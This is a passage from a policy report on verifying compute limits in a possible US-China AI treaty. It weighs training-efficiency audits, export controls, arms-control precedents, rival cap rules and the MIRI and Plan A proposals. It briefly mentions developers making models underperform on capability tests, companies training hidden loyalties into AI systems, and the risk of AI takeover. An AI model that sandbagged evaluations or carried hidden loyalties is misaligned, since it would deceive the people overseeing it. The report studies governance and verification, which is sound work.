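| Efficient | 100,000 | 9 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Trailing | 50,000 | 2 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 |

The efficient state has the strongest reason to refuse. It starts with the same effective capacity as the chip-rich state, but if its training methods leak even once, it will have only a third of its rival's capacity. It would also prefer a cap on physical compute. Under a cap of 3.3 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, it could train a model with the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁷ reference FLOP, while the chip-rich state could reach only 10²⁷. An audited cap of 10²⁷ reference FLOP would cut the efficient state's allowance to 1.1 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP.

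The chip-rich state risks little by asking for audits, since its main advantage is hardware, which can't leak. The trailing state would gain from any leak and has few secrets of its own to lose, so the other two will distrust its inspectors. It may still refuse to be audited if a low multiplier would expose it to pressure, or if it thinks the agreement would keep it in last place.

Real countries don't fit these roles exactly. The United States has the better chips. In November 2026 its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That gives China a strong reason to value efficiency, but nobody has shown publicly which country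 has the better secret training methods. If American companies lead on both chips and methods, the United States also has a lot to lose from an audit. Suppose it had 300,000 chips and a multiplier of 9, while its rival had 100,000 chips and a multiplier of 3. A leak that raised the rival's multiplier to 9 would cut the American advantage from ninefold to threefold.

### What the two governments have done

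On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports, with comments open until 15 November. The announcement, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), covers technologies for large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of these technologies, including sales and licences of intellectual property. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Regulators had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about limiting transfers of key training data, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter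 export controls on AI models and chips*. Because training data is part of the training method, such limits could also affect an audit.

These rules are not a refusal of inspection. In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that they were not aimed at any country and that China supported dialogue, as an equal, on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. But the spokesperson also said that an export is controlled if it moves restricted technology from China to somewhere else. If the final list includes a developer's training method, sending that method to a sealed facility in a third country would probably count as a controlled export, even if the files were encrypted. The draft makes licences nearly automatic for open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. Treaty drafters could ask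 for the same treatment for verification.

American export law creates a different obstacle. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the US government put export controls on training methods, a Chinese inspector reading code in California could need an export licence. A sealed test in which no person reads the code might avoid this problem.

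The US government has also applied export controls to models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the plan in May. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October.

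Accusations of theft make it harder politically to give a rival's inspectors access. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The next month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. A US official who proposed letting Chinese inspectors into an American laboratory would have to address both cases, even though distillation does not reveal training methods, which are what an efficiency audit might leak.

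U.S.-China talks have moved forward on other matters. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At the White House in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

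Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not discuss what superintelligence means. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

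Public accounts of these meetings do not mention inspections, efficiency multipliers or limits on training. The closest item is a plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent described it before the meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually provide the performance measure for a declaration, but they would reveal nothing about training.

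The nearest thing to a stated refusal in 2026 is therefore an objection to limits in general, not to efficiency audits specifically. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. A leak-proof test would not answer that objection. The best example of a refusal that explicitly cites secrets is from biology. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and its envoy said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The claim that China or the United States would reject an efficiency audit on the same grounds is still a prediction, though a reasonable one.

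### Offers that might change the answer

**Outside estimates** of a rival's multiplier need no permission, because a state can test any model it can reach. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft controls do not cover access through programming interfaces, so they would leave this route open. Chinese testing of American models is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and an American company that noticed a Chinese government tester might suspect distillation. The two governments could solve this by approving official testers for each other's public models. Better outside estimates would also make audits easier to accept, because a state gives away little by declaring a multiplier that its rival already knows to within a factor of two.

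Coarse bands limit what a rival can learn from a declared multiplier. If every developer in a band gets the same allowance, a rival that measures a developer's power use can work out only which band the developer is in. However, most developers would get a smaller allowance with bands, and bands would not stop an inspector or a faulty machine from leaking the training method.

**Reciprocal access** gives each state something to lose if it abuses what it learns. It works best when the two sides' secrets are worth about the same. In the table, if every state learned every method, the chip-rich state would have three times the capacity of the efficient one, so the efficient state has no reason to consider the exchange fair. The two sides could test the facility and procedures at little risk by starting with old training recipes that most of the field has already matched. China's commerce ministry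 says it will remove outdated technologies from its control list, which might make such a trial easier to license.

In 1955 Khrushchev dismissed an American proposal for mutual surveillance flights as spying. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year should police a ban on underground nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered two or three and the United States wanted seven, so that year's treaty left underground tests out. The best evidence that such refusals can end comes from missile arms control.

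Mikhail Gorbachev reversed the Soviet position in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At Votkinsk, the inspectors could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister to check that it was not a banned type, but they could not study the whole design.

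In 1987 the United States dropped its demand for the right to inspect any suspicious site, once it had to consider Soviet inspectors visiting American weapons plants. A government may ask for more access than it would grant, particularly when it expects the other side to refuse.

Experts disagree about how much technology contributed to Gorbachev's reversal. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the realistic options late in the Cold War. But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals have to be open to a deal before the details of verifying it matter, and his reversal fits that argument. An efficiency test that exposed no proprietary training methods would remove one reason for refusing, but it would help only if both governments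 already wanted a cap.

Missiles were also easier to verify than multipliers. Because the ban was total, a single banned missile proved a violation, and inspectors did not have to measure its performance. Even so, US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification".

States that accept verification may also later withdraw from it. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and how Russia suspended the transparency measures of New START, a later nuclear treaty, in 2023. States considering an efficiency audit would have to plan for a similar collapse. A government can stop inspections of its missile bases and move the missiles, but a rival that has learned a training method will still know it after the agreement ends.

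## Choosing a rule when the multiplier stays uncertain

Treaty drafters may have to set a limit before anyone can measure a rival's multiplier precisely, and perhaps without the rival's consent to an audit. How they choose to account for that uncertainty affects whether developers gain by lying, how much developers have to reveal, and who exceeds the limit when an estimate is wrong.

### Who gains from a false number

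Under a cap on effective compute, a developer gains by understating its multiplier, because a lower figure allows it more physical compute. But a company raising money is tempted to exaggerate its multiplier so that investors think its methods are better than its competitors', and a state may hope to deter a rival by exaggerating. A state might even want a high figure while it negotiates its share of an agreement and a low one once the cap applies.

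Overstating is the smaller problem for a verifier. A developer that declares a multiplier of 10 when the true one is 3 is allowed only 10²⁶ physical FLOP, so its model reaches 30% of the cap. The verifier can also ask for a demonstration, which the developer can't give. Understating lets a developer exceed the cap and is much harder to disprove, because the developer can always demonstrate an older recipe. Requiring companies to give investors and the verifier the same figure would help, since executives who mislead investors risk prosecution. This rule wouldn't affect state programmes, which have no investors.

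### Five rules compared

The next table shows how much effective compute honest developers with true multipliers of 3, 5 and 10 can reach under five rules, as a multiple of the cap of 10²⁷ reference FLOP. The bands run from 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16, and the verifier assumes each multiplier is at the top of its band. The common multiplier is 5, the default for developers that disclose nothing is 10, and the limit on physical compute starts at 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

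| Rule | True multiplier 3 | True multiplier 5 | True multiplier 10 | Extra compute if the third developer passes as a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually verified multipliers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3x |
| Broad bands | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 4x |
| One common multiplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | None |
| High default without disclosure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3x |
| Physical limit, lowered periodically | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | None |

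The two rules that remove the reward for lying, a common multiplier and a physical limit, are also the ones that let an honest developer exceed the cap. A common multiplier of 5 is equivalent to a physical limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rules differ only in how the number changes later. A common multiplier changes with new estimates of the field's efficiency, while a physical limit can follow a fixed schedule.

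| Rule | What the verifier must check | What rivals learn | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually verified multipliers | Every developer's recipe, and that the run used it | Each multiplier and every jump in it | A developer passes off an old recipe as its current one |
| Broad bands | The same, but only well enough to choose a band | The band, and moves between bands | Small errors near an edge have large effects |
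| One common multiplier | Physical compute, and the efficiency of the field | Nothing about individual developers | Developers with better methods exceed the cap |
| High default without disclosure | Only developers that ask for more compute | The multipliers of those that disclose, and something about the rest | A developer above the default exceeds the cap |
| Physical limit, lowered periodically | Physical compute | Nothing about individual developers | Methods improve faster or slower than the schedule assumes |

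Bands would create disputes at their edges. A developer with a multiplier of 7.9 may use 1.25 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, while one with 8.1 may use only half as much. No available test can tell the two apart, so the band assigned to a developer near an edge would be close to random.

The difficulty with a physical limit is choosing how fast to lower it. Suppose the agency divides the limit by 2.7 every year, following the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. If methods actually improve at the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured, a developer that could just reach the cap at the start can reach only a third of it after two years. If they improve at Ho's best guess of 10x a year, the same developer can reach nearly 14 times the cap. The agency could correct the schedule by testing finished models, but each correction would come after those models exist.

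A limit on physical compute also increases the reward for finding more efficient training methods and keeping them secret, because a developer that can't buy more compute can increase its effective compute only by improving efficiency. Under a cap on effective compute, a method that doubles efficiency only halves the cost of reaching the cap.

### What silence reveals

A high default puts the burden of proof on developers. Every developer starts with a multiplier of 10 and may use 10²⁶ physical FLOP without revealing anything. A developer that proves its multiplier is 3 may use 3.3 × 10²⁶, and one that proves a multiplier of 5 may use 2 × 10²⁶. A developer whose multiplier is 10 gains nothing by proving it, so it stays silent, and everyone can infer its multiplier from its silence.

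The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the general result in 1981. They considered a seller who can prove the quality of a product but can't lie about it. Sellers of the best products disclose, so buyers lower their opinion of the silent ones. The best of the remaining sellers then gain by disclosing too, and this continues until only the worst are silent. The verifier doesn't have to start by assuming the worst about silent developers. If it first assigned them the average of the three multipliers, 6, the developers with 3 and 5 would still disclose, and the verifier would then raise its estimate for the silent one to 10.

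The result depends on proof, which is difficult here. A seller has to show that a product is at least as good as claimed, but a developer asking for more compute has to show that its multiplier is *at most* 3. A developer with a true multiplier of 10 could use a year-old recipe in both the sealed test and the production run. It would stay within the cap and keep its better method secret, but would pay for 3.3 times as much computing as that method needs. Disclosure therefore reveals how good the recipe in use is, but a developer rich enough to run an inefficient recipe can still hide its best one.

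Some developers will also value secrecy more than compute. If the developer with a multiplier of 5 thinks an audit might expose its method, it may accept half the allowance to avoid one. Rivals would then be unable to distinguish its silence from the third developer's, and would learn less about both. An advantage of the rule is that a state that refuses inspectors can still take part by accepting a known reduction in its allowance.

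The default multiplier has to be high enough to keep silent developers under the cap. A silent developer with a multiplier of 20 would reach twice the cap, and at 2.7x a year, a multiplier of 10 would grow to 20 in about eight months. The default therefore has to rise on a schedule, which involves the same uncertainty about the rate of progress as a physical limit does. In effect, the rule is a strict physical limit of 10²⁶ FLOP with a way to qualify for more. It looks like the most usable of the five rules when some developers will accept an audit and others won't, although those who refuse will often get less compute than they should.

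### A physical limit with a ban on research

MIRI's draft treaty combines a physical limit with an attempt to stop multipliers from growing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a way to delay, possibly for decades, AI that is far better than people at every cognitive task. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the cap in the running example and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Models from before the agreement may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

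Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. They also accept that a limit on FLOP cannot work alone. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, holding capability constant would mean lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, and the draft lets clusters of that size operate outside monitored facilities. A single large discovery could make the lower limit necessary sooner, with little warning.

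The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. An international technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

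The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either government could block a reduction that hurt its own developers.

This approach avoids measuring multipliers, but it still exposes methods. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to submit all its training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Although they can't leave with storage devices, they could still remember what they read. A leak would matter less if the research ban worked, because there would be few new secrets to steal. If the ban failed, a hidden method would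 be especially valuable because everyone else would still be using approved ones. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

### Tradable permits weighted by risk

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) also starts from physical compute but adjusts it with a multiplier based on safety rather than training efficiency. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs over a period, and developers would buy and sell permits to use it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and developers with better assessments would need fewer permits per unit of compute. With invented weights of 0.5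 for a careful company and 2 for a careless one, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the careful company and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the careless one.

The weight measures risk but not training efficiency, so regulators could set it without seeing a training recipe. But trading would tend to move compute to the developers with the best methods, who can get the most from each permit. Suppose developers with multipliers of 3, 5 and 10 each hold permits for 10²⁶ FLOP and have equal risk weights. Together they can use 1.8 × 10²⁷ reference FLOP. If the developer with the multiplier of 10 buys all the permits, the total rises to 3 × 10²⁷ with no extra physical compute, and that developer could use it all in one run at three times the cap in the running example. Rivals could also infer from high bids who has the best methods. A separate limit on each run would reduce the problem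 of concentrated compute, while weighting permits by efficiency would bring back the need to verify efficiency.

Christoph also warns that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and that regulators might issue too many permits, as the European Union did in the early years of its carbon market. He sees permits as one measure alongside safety evaluations and other rules.

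### Limits on measured capability

A limit on what a model can do does not require knowing the multiplier. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can ask for saved copies of a model during an approved run and order a pause if the copies show worrying abilities. In the running example, the same approach would catch some false declarations before the run ended. A developer with a multiplier of 10 would pass 10²⁷ reference FLOP a little over three weeks into its eleven-week run, and weekly tests could reveal this.

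In practice the warning would probably come later. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model, so a copy saved midway performs worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. Reasoning training and better prompts can add ability afterwards. Developers would also still have a reason to make a model underperform on the tests.

Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China centred on a limit on AI capability. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, describes a limit that both countries would raise together. Companies would keep training stronger models in data centres that both governments could audit, then pause in the mid-2030s,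 when the models would be about as capable as the most brilliant people.

### Publishing the methods

Plan A would also end the secrecy about training methods that makes multipliers so hard to verify. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said its second founding principle, after buying time, is "total research transparency". Model weights and customer data would stay protected, but as Ajeya Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see almost everything else that an AI researcher can see, including training code, architectures and scaling curves, and could run the same experiments.

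Anyone with enough compute could then check a multiplier directly. Developers could also copy one another's improvements, so their multipliers would converge and a common multiplier would fit them all better. Some secrets would remain, because the plan keeps a significant share of the training data inside the data centres, and data may be the largest source of efficiency gains. But outsiders could still run experiments on that data there, much as in a sealed test open to everyone.

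Cotra argues that open research would remove the restrictions on what evaluators such as METR can ask and discuss. Regulators would not need to anticipate every loophole, because competitors' researchers would have the expertise and a strong incentive to point out breaches as they happened. Openness would also make it harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty into an AI system that a government or army relies on.

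Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which her own organization, METR, is trying to develop. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI praising the plan's openness, but lists the belief that America or China would never agree among the most common criticisms. Nate Soares of MIRI admired the plan but still preferred a complete shutdown of AI development.

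The AI Futures Project also considered more secretive versions. In one, researchers and auditors would work inside a guarded site and release only redacted reports, but researchers could still go home. In the strictest, nobody who knew the methods could leave or send out more than minimal information. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to hidden projects under full openness, 47% with the guarded site and 14% under the strictest version. The guarded site's figure is so high mainly because people can carry ideas out in their heads. The AI Futures Project recommends full openness anyway, because it fears badly informed regulation more than hidden projects.

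That judgement depends on how much compute a hidden project could have. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a hidden project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Open research would make the remaining chips more useful. If published methods were three times as efficient as those a hidden project could develop alone, it could do as much with 1.5% of the world's chips as it could otherwise do with 4.5%.

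### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson raises a different worry in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so banned algorithms accumulate. If permitted methods had a multiplier of 3 and the banned ones would raise it to 30, a country that left the deal could increase its effective compute tenfold without adding any chips.

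Compute would also accumulate, because Plan A slows software progress from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway period of AI-driven AI research five times as fast. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed, the period would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as without the extra chips, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed a factor of about 3 instead of 5, which would make the period roughly 10 times as fast in 2033 and 80 times as fast in 2040. Even on his lower figures, a failed agreement could leave the world in more danger than no agreement.

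Kokotajlo proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments would hold switches that could disable them. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, so that each country could easily reach the other's centres. If the deal failed, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had when it began.

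Forethought had already questioned whether a government would go through with this. A country that caught its rival cheating would also lose its own data centres, and probably chip factories and much of an economy that by then depended on AI, so it might prefer to race. The cheater could also have copied its model weights and methods elsewhere before the destruction. Destroying data centres also doesn't deal with stockpiled algorithms, since nobody can destroy a published idea. The AI Futures Project would guard against them mainly by slowing the research itself, partly through regulation and partly because companies would earn less from discoveries they had to share.

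Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree more directly about the American lead. Davidson objects that China would catch up fully on algorithms and almost fully on compute, leaving it better placed to win if the deal collapsed. He fears that a Chinese victory would produce a single global dictator. Kokotajlo sees letting other countries catch up as one of the aims, because if several companies were all in one country, its government could turn them into a monopoly by taking them over. Davidson calls his objection far from decisive because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

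Davidson leans towards the reverse order, in which governments first freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas few governments would agree to destroy chips they already had. But nearly all growth in effective compute would then come from the multiplier, which is the harder factor to verify. To keep better software from helping hidden projects, he suggests favouring algorithms that work well only with large amounts of compute, but a small sealed test would underestimate those algorithms.
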